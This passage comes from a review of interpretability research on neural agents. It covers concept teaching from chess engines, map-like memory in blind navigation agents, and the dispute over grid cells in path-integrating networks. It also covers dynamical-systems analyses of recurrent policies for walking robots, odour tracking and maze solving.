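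*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a stricter design, comparing learners who see an engine's recommended moves with no explanation, an empty placebo explanation, or a useful one. It teaches basic tactics, forks and pins, so it doesn't test whether anyone can learn a new concept from a network. Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. The transformer it examines drops from grandmaster level to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, so concepts found in standard chess may not carry over.

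The study gives reasonable evidence that the four players came to agree with AlphaZero more often on positions of this kind. They may have learned the particular concepts behind the vectors, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the effect of practice.

### Knowledge about chess and knowledge about the network

The advice to provoke the h-pawn before retreating the bishop is a claim about chess that anyone with a strong engine can check. It would remain true even if the vector that led to it played no part in AlphaZero's decisions, so the teaching experiment shows little about how the network works. To learn that, researchers would have to edit the new vectors inside AlphaZero and see whether its plans changed as predicted. The probes used by McGrath and colleagues reveal something about the network, but they found only chess concepts that people already had.

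People can also learn from a machine without examining its internals. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites 2023 research that found human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. In the experiment reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), people learned machine-discovered strategies and applied them to new variations of the task. The strategies then passed from one generation of players to the next, until every player in the last generation had learned through a chain that began with a machine.

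It is unclear whether the concept vectors pick out better teaching examples than a simpler rule would, such as choosing positions where AlphaZero and strong players disagree. Schut and colleagues compared their prototypes with random positions but not with such a rule.

Later work on Leela studies the network itself. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's attention and feed-forward steps with sparse layers that approximate the same computation using a few active features at a time. They traced tactical considerations through these features, tested them with causal interventions and found that the network processes several in parallel. This fits the design of Leela's policy head, which computes each move's logit separately. The finding helps explain how Leela chooses its moves but would not teach a chess player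 which move to play.

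## Maps, memory and grid-like cells in agents that navigate

An agent walking through a house has to rely on its hidden state for whatever it can't currently observe, whereas a chess network is given the position of every piece. Researchers have looked for maps in the hidden states of navigating agents. Others have trained networks to track their own position and looked for counterparts of grid cells, neurons that mammals use for the same purpose. The search for grid cells led to a long dispute over how much of what researchers find in a network comes from how they set up its training.

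### Crossing a house without sight

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point, such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start", in three-dimensional copies of real houses. The agents have no camera and no sense of touch. At each step, an agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. Each agent's network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and its hidden state is a list of 3,072 numbers with no spatial layout.

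Wijmans and colleagues describe the agents as sensing only their own motion, but the simulator adds up the movements for them. At every step, it gives the network the agent's exact position and heading relative to the start, along with the goal's coordinates, so the network never has to work out where the agent is. The agent can detect walls only by bumping into them, when a forward step moves it less far than usual.

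In 1,008 episodes in unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. To measure efficiency, the researchers used a score called SPL:

SPL = mean[ S · d / max(d, l) ]

Here S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest route, and l is the length of the agent's path. The agents scored 62.9 per cent. A hand-written algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46 per cent, even with an oracle choosing whether it should turn left or right. An agent from earlier work that had a depth camera scored 83.0 per cent.

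The blind agents also spend most of their time close to walls, although they would get more reward by walking straight. To find out why, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates. These agents learned to take almost perfect shortest paths and never followed walls, but failed completely in other houses. Following walls therefore seems to be a strategy for houses the agent doesn't know.

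### A thousand steps of memory

To measure how far back the agent's memory goes, the researchers rebuilt its hidden state at every step from only the last *k* observations. With *k* = 1, the agent almost never succeeded, even though it still received its own position and the goal's. Performance kept improving until *k* reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent walks 89 metres on average. Cutting the memory short puts the network in situations that did not occur in training, so the researchers also trained agents with a fixed memory limit. These agents did better at each limit than the original agent with its memory cut, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, they did not match the original agent with its full memory. The network therefore uses information from hundreds of steps ago. Since its input already includes its position, this information is probably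 about the house or the route so far.

The hidden state also contains a record of collisions. A linear probe identified whether the last action had caused one with 98 per cent accuracy, and a probe restricted to 10 of the 3,072 numbers still reached 96 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, but always giving the more common answer could score higher if collisions and free steps are not equally frequent. They call the 10 units collision-detection neurons but did not silence them to test whether the agent needs them to cope with walls.

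### Moving a memory into a second agent

The best-known experiment tests whether the hidden state contains anything like a map. One agent walks from a start to a goal. The researchers then place a second agent at the start and give it the first agent's final hidden state as its initial memory. The second agent has the same design but was trained separately to use such memories. It scored an SPL of 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 for the first agent.

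This comparison exaggerates the value of the memory. The researchers left out the 5 per cent of episodes in which the first agent failed, and the first agent's score over the remaining episodes works out at about 66. They also tested two control groups of second agents, one starting with an empty memory and the other with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. Agents given the transplanted memory scored about 13 points higher than both groups, which is a better estimate of what the memory contributes. The two control groups scored about the same, so the useful information comes from what the first agent learned and not simply from running a path through a recurrent network.

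The transplant worked equally well when the second agent had to walk back from the goal to the start, so the memory is more than a list of actions to repeat. In a harder version, the second agent received no position readings and had to rely on the memory and its own previous actions. It still often navigated distances of up to 5 metres.

The second agent acts as a very powerful probe because it learned to interpret the first agent's memory. The experiment shows that a network can use information in that memory to find a good route, but not that the first agent uses it this way, since the first agent never walks the same route twice.

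### Decoded floor plans and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final hidden state, covering everything within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by the area where the drawn and true plans overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. The average score was 32.5 per cent for the trained agent and 12.5 per cent for an untrained network. Some plans included walls the agent had never touched. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor. As Wijmans and colleagues note, the second wall must come partly from what the decoder learned about houses.

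A decoder given only the list of places the agent visited would have been a useful control. Those places are all free of obstacles, so the path and some knowledge of typical houses might be enough to produce a reasonable floor plan.

The hidden state isn't a complete record of the path, however. When the researchers decoded where the agent had been 100 steps earlier, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when they used a hidden state from a different episode. But the decoders did worse on detours, such as when the agent walks into a blind alley and comes back out. In 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62 per cent contained at least one detour, and the detours lasted 101 steps on average. The agent seems to keep what helps it reach the goal and lose much of the rest.

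The second agent may skip a blind alley because the transplanted memory largely omits it and mainly contains the route that worked. This is a simpler explanation than the agent using a map to find a shorter way. Wijmans and colleagues agree that forgetting explains part of the improvement. It can't easily explain all of it, because the second agent also crosses parts of the floor that the first never visited. In episodes where the first agent's route was less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that route, or 0.55 metres on the way back. These small distances are more consistent with cutting corners than with finding new rooms.

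The memory is therefore a "map" only in a loose sense. Wijmans and colleagues use the word for any spatial information that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they make no claim about how the weights store it.

They also repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, with conflicting results. The untrained network's memory produced better plans than the trained agent's by the overlap score (42.9 per cent against 40.1), but worse plans by a score that gives free and blocked squares equal weight (53.1 against 61.8). An agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it, so there may be little to decode. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) reports a similar difficulty with recurrent models that receive images. In its larger maze, always giving the same answer predicts walls with 78.3 per cent accuracy, and models with memory barely outperformed a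 model without it.

### Foraging with an added lesson in position

The agents in ForageWorld, the landscape built by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, can see their surroundings but never receive their position as an input. They have to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where the agent has just eaten, so it has to leave a patch and return later. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum:

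R = 0.1 × [ 1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5) ]

Memory clearly helps. An agent whose network had no recurrence got trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted linear probes that use the 512 numbers in the hidden state to predict the distance and direction from the agent's current position to its position at another time. They trained each probe on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the last quarter. For positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, the probes beat a baseline that always predicts the average displacement. The researchers conclude that the agents have a long memory and a long planning horizon, and that both emerge without a world model.

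Their standard agents, however, had help from a second training objective. Besides choosing actions, the network had to output its position relative to the start, and training penalised the error:

L_aux = mean ‖ p̂ − p ‖²

Here p̂ is the reported position and p the true one. Without this added loss, the probes did no better than the baseline, so the reward alone did not produce a decodable position code. The agents trained without the loss did worse in large landscapes, so the code is apparently useful there, but their movement patterns hardly changed. They may store positions in a form that a linear probe can't read, or find their way back to food without tracking their position precisely.

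### Planning or predictable movement

Decoding an agent's future positions is weak evidence of planning, even with the added loss. Suppose an agent does no planning and wanders at random, but tends to drift back to the centre of the landscape, so that each step removes on average 1 per cent of its distance from the centre. After 50 steps, it will on average have covered about 40 per cent of the way back. A probe that can read only the agent's current position can use this drift to predict its displacement with an error about 10 per cent lower than the baseline's. Over 100 steps, the error is about 17 per cent lower.

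The same calculation works backwards in time. If the wandering agent is now far from the centre, it was probably closer 50 steps ago, so a probe could also appear to detect memory. Real ForageWorld agents start at the centre, return there periodically and often walk in straight lines, which makes their movements easier to predict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the probes for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units. This overlap would be expected if both kinds of probe partly read the current position, though the sets overlapped less at longer intervals.

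A better baseline would predict future positions from the agent's current position, its recent movements and what it can see. If the hidden state still predicted them more accurately, it would contain information beyond these inputs, perhaps a destination. To call this a plan in the sense Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban, we would also need evidence that the agent evaluates it and that it guides the agent's actions. An experimenter could test whether it guides actions by editing the destination encoded in the hidden state and checking whether the agent goes to a different patch.

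By contrast, probes could predict the blind agents' positions about 10 steps ahead, but over longer periods they did no better than probes given the hidden state from the wrong episode, and by one measure did worse. Wijmans and colleagues point out that the agent can't foresee a detour, because it would not set out on a path it expected to retrace, so the longer-range probes made large errors whenever the agent turned back.

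### What influences the choice of patch

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also studied which food patches the agents returned to. They fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 data points from five agents, each recording whether the agent chose a given patch. They treated each choice as made 50 steps before the agent ate at the patch. The standard errors are all similar, which suggests that the variables share a scale and their coefficients can be compared. The last column shows how the odds of choosing a patch change when a variable rises by one unit.

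| Property of the patch | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | 0.55 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | 1.70 |
| Error in the agent's reported position there | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.093 | 0.91 |
| Earlier eating there | −0.080 | 0.92 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.94 |
| Earlier drinking there | 0.007 | 1.01 |

All but the last are statistically significant. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and slightly avoided those with predators. The coefficient for time spent in a patch is negative, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer.

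The regression's largest effect, the preference for recently visited patches, is hard to interpret because the regression doesn't include the distance to each patch. A recently visited patch is usually nearby, so an agent that went to the closest food would also appear to prefer recent patches. Together, the variables explain only a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12. A regression on behaviour also can't show whether the network stores a list of patches with their properties. The effect of the position error can be measured only in agents trained with the added loss, because without it they don't report a position.

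### Small memory circuits in DreamerV3

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the weights behind memory in DreamerV3, a model-based agent, rather than the contents of that memory. The method searches for a small subnetwork, or circuit, that can do the task by itself. It found circuits that kept the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16 per cent of its parameters. Sobotka then used the circuits to decide how to edit the agent's weights, and the edits changed its behaviour as intended 90 per cent of the time on average.

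The edits are causal evidence that these circuits affect the agent's behaviour. The 0.16 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because the search can select any subnetwork that performs well. Sobotka also found that applying a circuit to an earlier, undertrained copy of the agent improved its performance. This suggests that important parts of the circuit are present early in training. It also means choosing which weights to keep can itself improve performance, so a circuit that performs the task on its own may not work exactly as the full network does.

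### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell fires whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, within which all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Biologists have good evidence that these cells support path integration, the process of tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. The review *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why a module suits this purpose. If one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to activate is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is in the room.

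In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track position from movement and found units that responded in a grid-like pattern. They then used this network in an agent that learned to navigate by reinforcement learning, and reported that it helped the agent navigate. The network had learned to track position from correct answers rather than from reward. Still, the result seemed to show that a network and a brain had developed the same solution to the same problem.

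In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for why networks develop hexagonal grid cells if they learn path integration and their activations can't be negative. They also argued that the grid-like units reported earlier by Banino and colleagues could not be told apart from smoothed random noise.

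### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a position in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, varying the type of network, the training method and the form of the output. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. Most of the networks learned to track the position to within 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that scored high enough to count as grid-like.

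The form of the output made the main difference. A network can report its position as two coordinates, or through several hundred output units that each respond most strongly at one place, somewhat like the place cells in an animal's hippocampus. Coordinates did not produce grid cells, and neither did output units with a simple bell-shaped response. Grids appeared when each output unit had a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition:

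f(x) = α_E exp( −x² / 2σ_E² ) − α_I exp( −x² / 2σ_I² )

Here x is the distance from the unit's preferred place, and the second, wider bell curve produces the ring. Even this worked only for a narrow range of settings.

The shape of this function helps explain why. A pattern in space can be broken down into waves of different lengths. A single bell curve consists mostly of very long waves. Subtracting a wider curve with the same total volume removes the longest ones, which leaves one wavelength stronger than all the others. If the wider curve is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strongest wavelength is about 6.5 times σ_E. With a σ_E of 10 centimetres, the targets the network has to learn favour a pattern that repeats every 65 centimetres. Representing this wavelength helps the network reproduce many such bumps, and a rule against negative activations favours combining waves in three directions,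 which gives a hexagonal lattice.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the grid spacing depends on the bump width researchers choose, and that wider bumps produce wider grids. Each network developed only one spacing, whereas an animal has several modules whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4. Chance also affected the outcome. In one search of 1,086 training runs, all within a range of settings where the theory predicts grids, only one run produced clearer grids than the reference networks, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did not.

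They also report that the grid-like patterns that Banino and colleagues found disappear when the network is trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout has nothing to do with navigation, so here too a general design choice mattered more than the task.

### The reply and a partial settlement

Sorscher and colleagues responded in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that grid cells appear reliably under the conditions their theory specifies and that the theory predicts their absence elsewhere. On this view, a count of failures across thousands of networks is weak evidence against the theory, because most of the networks did not meet its conditions. This is a reasonable answer to the overall count, but a weaker one to the 1,086 runs that Schaeffer and colleagues chose because they did meet those conditions.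 The critics then published two more papers. One of them, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), concludes that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. One question was when a theory predicts grid cells, and the other was whether training on path integration would have led anyone to predict grid cells if biologists had not already discovered them. Dorrell and Whittington think the need for finely tuned settings doesn't refute the theory, since a brain could have those settings. They consider the ring of inhibition a more serious problem, because the explanation depends on it and nobody has observed it in real place cells.

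Dorrell and Whittington nevertheless conclude that path integration is part of the explanation. Models that only have to encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal patterns, but the lattices point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up, as in animals. To get several modules, a model also needs a training objective that stops rewarding it for separating two places once it can tell them apart. Two models have produced several modules this way, one from Dorrell and colleagues and one from Schaeffer and colleagues, the critics of the earlier work. Dorrell and Whittington are therefore partly reviewing their own theory, but their conclusion is supported by a rival team finding the same ingredients useful.

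It is still unclear what the grid units do in a network. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which other units, which respond in parallel bands across the room, track position. The network can still do path integration without its grid units. A later analysis found that the network splits movement into two directions and tracks each with activity that travels around a ring. It then builds the grid from the bands because the training objective requires it. In brains, by contrast, the grid cells themselves seem to track position.

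### Telling what the task requires from what the researcher chose

Networks that succeed without a structure are the clearest evidence that a task doesn't require it. The thousands of networks that tracked their position without grid cells show that path integration alone doesn't require them. Path integration might still require grid cells under additional limits, such as a shortage of neurons and a ban on negative activity. A claim that a task requires a structure therefore has to specify the limits as well as the task.

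Training several networks from different seeds is not enough to show that the task explains a structure, because the networks still share all of the researcher's other choices. For example, the five networks in which Taufeeque and colleagues found similar Sokoban kernels all had a hidden state shaped like the board. A more demanding test varies the choices that should not matter if the task explains the structure. Two structures that seemed to come from the task turned out to depend on such choices. In the grid-cell networks, changing the width of the output bumps changed the spacing of the grid, and in ForageWorld, removing the added loss removed the decodable position code.

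The blind agents' memories meet this standard better. Their training rewarded only progress towards a goal and did not require the network to report its position or draw a map. But all of these agents had the same type of network and received perfect position readings, and the results for agents with a camera were inconclusive. Blindness, rather than navigation in general, seems to have made it useful to store so much about the house. Testing agents with noisy position readings or a different type of memory would show how far the result extends.

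Finding the same structure in networks trained on unrelated tasks also weakens its link to any one task. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour in memoryless networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as evidence that grid codes are useful in general. It could equally mean that the usual tests for grid-like activity are too easy to pass. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the standard score can be high for a unit whose activity has triangular symmetry but doesn't repeat across the room. Deleting the grid-like units would help decide between the two explanations, since performance should drop if the code is useful.

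## Activity over time in recurrent agents that walk, navigate and track odours

A stride or a turn unfolds over time. To explain one, researchers need to know how each hidden state leads to the next, as well as what a probe can read from the state at a single moment. Several studies therefore treat a recurrent agent as a dynamical system, a set of quantities with a rule that gives their next values from their current ones. Neuroscientists already describe large populations of neurons this way.

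### Trajectories, fixed points and cycles

A hidden state of 64 numbers is a point in a space of 64 dimensions. As the agent acts, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. To plot this path in fewer dimensions, researchers use principal component analysis. It finds the direction in which the recorded points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If the first two or three of these principal components account for most of the variance, a plot of them shows most of the movement. However, a component with little variance may have a large effect on behaviour.

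In a plain recurrent network, the rule is

h_t = tanh( W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b )

where x_t is the input and W_h, W_x and b are weights. A fixed point is a state that this rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Take a single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 and no input, so that h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1}). It has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. If the unit starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles near 0.96. The outer two points are attractors, which nearby trajectories approach, while 0 is unstable. With more units, a fixed point can attract in some directions and repel in others, which makes it a saddle point. An attractor can also be a closed loop, called a limit cycle, that nearby trajectories approach and then follow indefinitely.

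To classify a fixed point, researchers calculate how much a small displacement from it grows or shrinks in one step. For the single unit, the factor is 2(1 − h²), which is 2 at the unstable point and about 0.17 at the attractors. For a whole network, the factors are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Jacobian. Displacements shrink in directions where the eigenvalue's absolute value is below 1.

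### Network and environment as one loop

If the same unit receives a constant input of 1, only one fixed point remains, just below 1. Fixed points found without input may therefore not exist while the agent is acting. An acting agent also influences its own input. When a robot moves a leg, its sensor readings change, which changes the hidden state and then the next movement. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, therefore analyse a joint state made up of the environment's state s and the network's hidden state h:

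h_{t+1} = f( h_t, o_t )

s_{t+1} = T( s_t, a_t )

The observation o_t depends on s_t, and the action a_t depends on h_t, so neither equation can run without the other.

*BRAID* (2025), which presents a method for modelling neural recordings, warns that researchers who leave out external inputs can mistake patterns in those inputs for the network's own dynamics. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) separates the two by fitting a linear model to networks in three reinforcement-learning environments:

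V(t + δt) = A V(t) + B s(t)

Here V is the hidden state, and s combines the current observation with the previous action and reward. The matrix A describes how the network carries its state forward, and B describes how the input enters it. The input still depends partly on the agent's earlier hidden states, so the two form a loop. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) shows that networks trained inside a loop learn differently from networks trained on fixed inputs, even if they have the same architecture and arrive at the same solution.

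### A four-legged robot and its gait cycle

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, trained networks to control a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal, as it walks. On flat ground, the network receives 36 signals, including the commanded velocity and the speeds and angles of the body and joints. It outputs a torque for each of 12 joints. Its memory is an LSTM with 128 cells and a recurrent state of 256 numbers.

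They compared two versions of this controller. When adjusting the connection weights, training accounted for the effects of activations over up to 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) in LSTM16 but only four in LSTM4. During training, random forces pushed the robot with up to 0.23 times its weight in each direction. In tests with sideways pushes, LSTM16 reliably recovered from forces of about three times the robot's weight, while LSTM4 reliably recovered from 2.5 times the robot's weight in one direction and 1.5 times in the other.

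With the sensory input set to zero, LSTM16 had three fixed points: two attractors and a saddle point between them. LSTM4 had seven, including four saddle points. When told to stand in place, LSTM16 balanced without moving its feet, while LSTM4 kept stepping. Rush and colleagues link the extra saddle points to LSTM4's poorer balance. This is plausible, but they compared only one controller of each kind, too few to show that robust controllers generally have fewer saddle points.

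The fixed points lie in the middle of the loop the recurrent state follows during walking. Without sensory input, LSTM16's state spirals into one of its attractors instead of continuing round the loop. The gait cycle therefore depends on both this network and the moving body.

Rush and colleagues tested which directions in the recurrent state matter by pushing the state along its leading principal components while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. A push along the first component had a large effect and spread to other components, but a push along the fourth had little effect. The activity returned to its usual loop in less than half a gait cycle. The timing of the push also mattered. A push along the state's direction of movement at that moment shifted the timing of the gait, but a push across it had almost no effect.

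A point moving clockwise round a circle of radius 1 can show why. At the top of the circle the point is moving right, so a push of 0.5 to the right puts it about 27 degrees ahead. It then returns to the circle but stays ahead. If the same push comes a quarter of a turn later, when the point is at the far right and moving down, it moves the point straight outwards, and the point returns to the circle with its timing unchanged.

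These experiments provide causal evidence that the main components help time the gait. They don't show how the weights turn the recurrent state into torques. Any stable limit cycle would react much as this one does to pushes along and across it, so the similar results that Rush and colleagues cite from monkeys need not come from similar circuits.

### Following a smell through changing wind

Unlike walking, searching for a smell has no regular rhythm. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the source of an odour that drifts downwind in separate puffs. At each step, the agent senses only the local odour concentration and the two components of the wind relative to its heading. It then chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to move, within limits based on fruit flies. The network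 has 64 plain recurrent units. The researchers trained 14 networks from different seeds and analysed the five that performed best.

The agents behave in three ways, depending mainly on how long ago they last smelled the odour. When they smell it at least every half second, they fly towards the source or weave in and out along the plume's edge. After about half a second without it, they make large, irregular movements, usually across the wind. After a second or more without it, they spiral or swing from side to side. Singh and colleagues call these behaviours tracking, recovering and lost, and set the boundaries between them by eye.

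When the wind turns by 45 degrees, the plume already in the air keeps its old shape for a while. The agents then tend to fly along the plume's centreline, at about 45 degrees to the wind. Singh and colleagues predict that insects will do the same when the wind shifts, although an earlier study of insects in steady wind did not find that they track the centreline.

Five to eight principal components account for 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden state. Singh and colleagues looked for four quantities in this activity:

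| Quantity | Evidence in the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Direction the agent is facing | Visible pattern in plots |
| Time since the last odour | Visible pattern in plots |
| Average odour concentration over the last 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | Linear fit, r² of 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Average rate of odour encounters over the last 1.6 to 2.5 seconds | Linear fit, r² of 0.51 to 0.71 |

To test whether these quantities matter, they trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's actions. It was right 49 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the agent, when given only the current sensory input. Adding the four quantities raised its accuracy to between 67 and 84 per cent. The time since the last odour was always among the two most useful inputs. But the classifier received these quantities directly, not from the hidden state, so the result doesn't show that the agent's network uses the information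 about them in its hidden state.

The agents don't need much memory in steady wind, but it helps them when the wind changes. Singh and colleagues compared the recurrent agents with networks that had no hidden state and instead received the last 2 to 12 observations. A longer history helped most when the wind kept changing, and the recurrent agents performed best throughout. The researchers also converted each stable eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian into a memory length:

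τ = | 1 / ln |λ| |

An eigenvalue of 0.92, for example, gives 12 steps, or about half a second. Most memory lengths were 12 steps or shorter, but the longest in each network was between 57 and 117 steps. The calculation assumes zero input, so these lengths are only approximate for an agent in flight.

The researchers found no fixed points in these networks. In four of the five, the hidden state followed a near-periodic loop while the agent was lost and a funnel-shaped path during tracking. No external clock timed the loop, but the agent's own movement probably helped produce it. As the agent spiralled, the wind reached it from a steadily changing angle, which gave the network a periodic input.

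### How far the comparison with insects goes

The agents' upwind flights, crosswind searches and sharp turns resemble those of moths and flies. Insects also appear to use the direction they are facing and the time since they last met an odour. The agents differ most clearly from insects after losing the plume for longer, when many of them fly in spirals, whereas flying insects typically sweep across the wind in gradually widening casts.

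The preprint *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (2021) also timed the changes in the hidden state. In four of the five agents, the hidden state took longer to enter the lost pattern after the agent left the plume than to enter the tracking pattern after the agent returned. Flies similarly take about twice as long to start casting after they lose an odour as to surge upwind after they find one.

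The asymmetry may follow from the task. A puff of odour is immediate evidence that the plume is nearby, but short gaps between puffs are normal even inside the plume. Any good tracker should therefore react quickly to a smell and wait before concluding that it has lost the plume. The resemblance supports the view that flies and agents solve a similar problem, but it is weak evidence about whether their circuits are alike.

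### Closed loops in three kinds of network

Li and colleagues report that cycles appear much more widely. They trained agents to solve mazes and to play video games such as CoinRun, Heist and Jumper. Each maze is a 10 by 10 grid, and the agent sees only the nine squares around it. A trial has several episodes on the same level. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it found out earlier.

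The networks included plain recurrent networks, GRUs (which use gates to control how much of the hidden state to replace) and Mamba, a newer recurrent design for long sequences. The researchers trained some with a policy-gradient method and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that work better.

After a few episodes, an agent typically settles on a route and repeats it. Its hidden state then follows a closed loop once per episode. The hidden states at the start and end of the loop were only about 0.00001 apart, so the loops do close, and don't just appear to when plotted on a few principal components.

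Li and colleagues measured the stability of these loops by running a second copy of the system from a slightly different state. If δ is the distance between the two copies, the finite-time Lyapunov indicator is

λ(t, K) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} log( δ_{t+k+1} / δ_{t+k} )

If the separation halves at every step, each term is log(0.5), or −0.693. Over the 1,000 steps the researchers used, the sum is −693, and dividing by 999 gives about −0.69. A positive value means the copies drift apart. The indicator was negative for trained networks and positive for networks with random weights.

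A negative value of the indicator means that the system recovers from small disturbances. A system resting at a stable fixed point would also have a negative value, so the evidence for cycles has to combine the indicator with the closed trajectories.

When Li and colleagues changed an agent's hidden state or its environment, the hidden state usually returned to its loop quickly. It took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or fish move independently of the agent. The researchers suggest that these games provide less repetition because the agent has to keep reacting to what is currently on the screen.

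The comparison with random networks is less informative than it looks, because the scale of the random weights affects whether a network is stable. The single unit described earlier has an unstable fixed point at 0 with a recurrent weight of 2, but with a weight of 0.5 its state would always shrink towards 0. In the odour-tracking networks, training moved some eigenvalues of the recurrent weights from the stable range into the unstable one, so training doesn't simply turn unstable networks into stable ones. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, because a network can be unstable near zero and stable along the path it follows.

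### How much of the cycle comes from the task

Every episode in a trial begins in the same place on the same level, so once the agent repeats its route, it receives the same observations in the same order. Li and colleagues prove that such a periodic input produces a unique periodic trajectory in any region where the network is contracting, meaning that every step brings any two hidden states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating the input therefore brings all starting states in the region to the same cycle.

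A single unit with no training at all can do this. Let it halve its value at each step and receive an input of 1 at the start of every four-step episode:

h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t

The table shows two copies of the unit, one that starts at 0 and one that starts at 4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, from 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Episode 1, from 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
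| Episode 2, from 0 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Episode 2, from 4 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Episode 3, from 0 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Episode 3, from 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

By the third episode, the copies follow almost the same cycle. Their separation halves at every step, so the Lyapunov indicator is about −0.69. But the unit has learned nothing, and its cycle would fade if the episodes stopped. We would therefore expect a stable cycle with a negative indicator from any network with a fading memory in a repeating task.

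Li and colleagues argue that resets alone can't explain the cycles, because the agent's actions must keep producing the observations that drive it. To test this, they started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it a recorded sequence of observations. Many states settled into what the researchers call ghost orbits, stable cycles whose actions don't match the recorded route. Only certain clusters of cycles produced the right actions.

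The experiment does show that the trained network can retain information from before the repetition began. The network has many cycles for the same input, and which one it enters depends on its earlier state. The halving unit has only one cycle for a given input, so it retains nothing about where it started. Random networks reportedly had no cycles with the right actions, but this is weaker evidence, because there is no reason to expect a random network to reproduce a trained one's choices.

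The task thus sets the rhythm, and the network keeps it stable and produces the actions that sustain it. The training also favours repetition, since in the mazes it rewarded a short route in the last episode of each trial. Li and colleagues call the cycles universal, but they tested only trials made of repeated episodes, though they varied the network, the training method and the game. They acknowledge that agents in continuous tasks might settle into fixed points or chaotic activity instead. A direct test would be to change the episode length, or stop resetting the agent, and check whether the hidden state keeps its old rhythm.

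*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), which studied networks outside reinforcement learning, reports that only some of them learned to represent numbers by the timing of an oscillation. Others learned different solutions to the same task, which is another reason for caution.

### From stable cycles to generalisation

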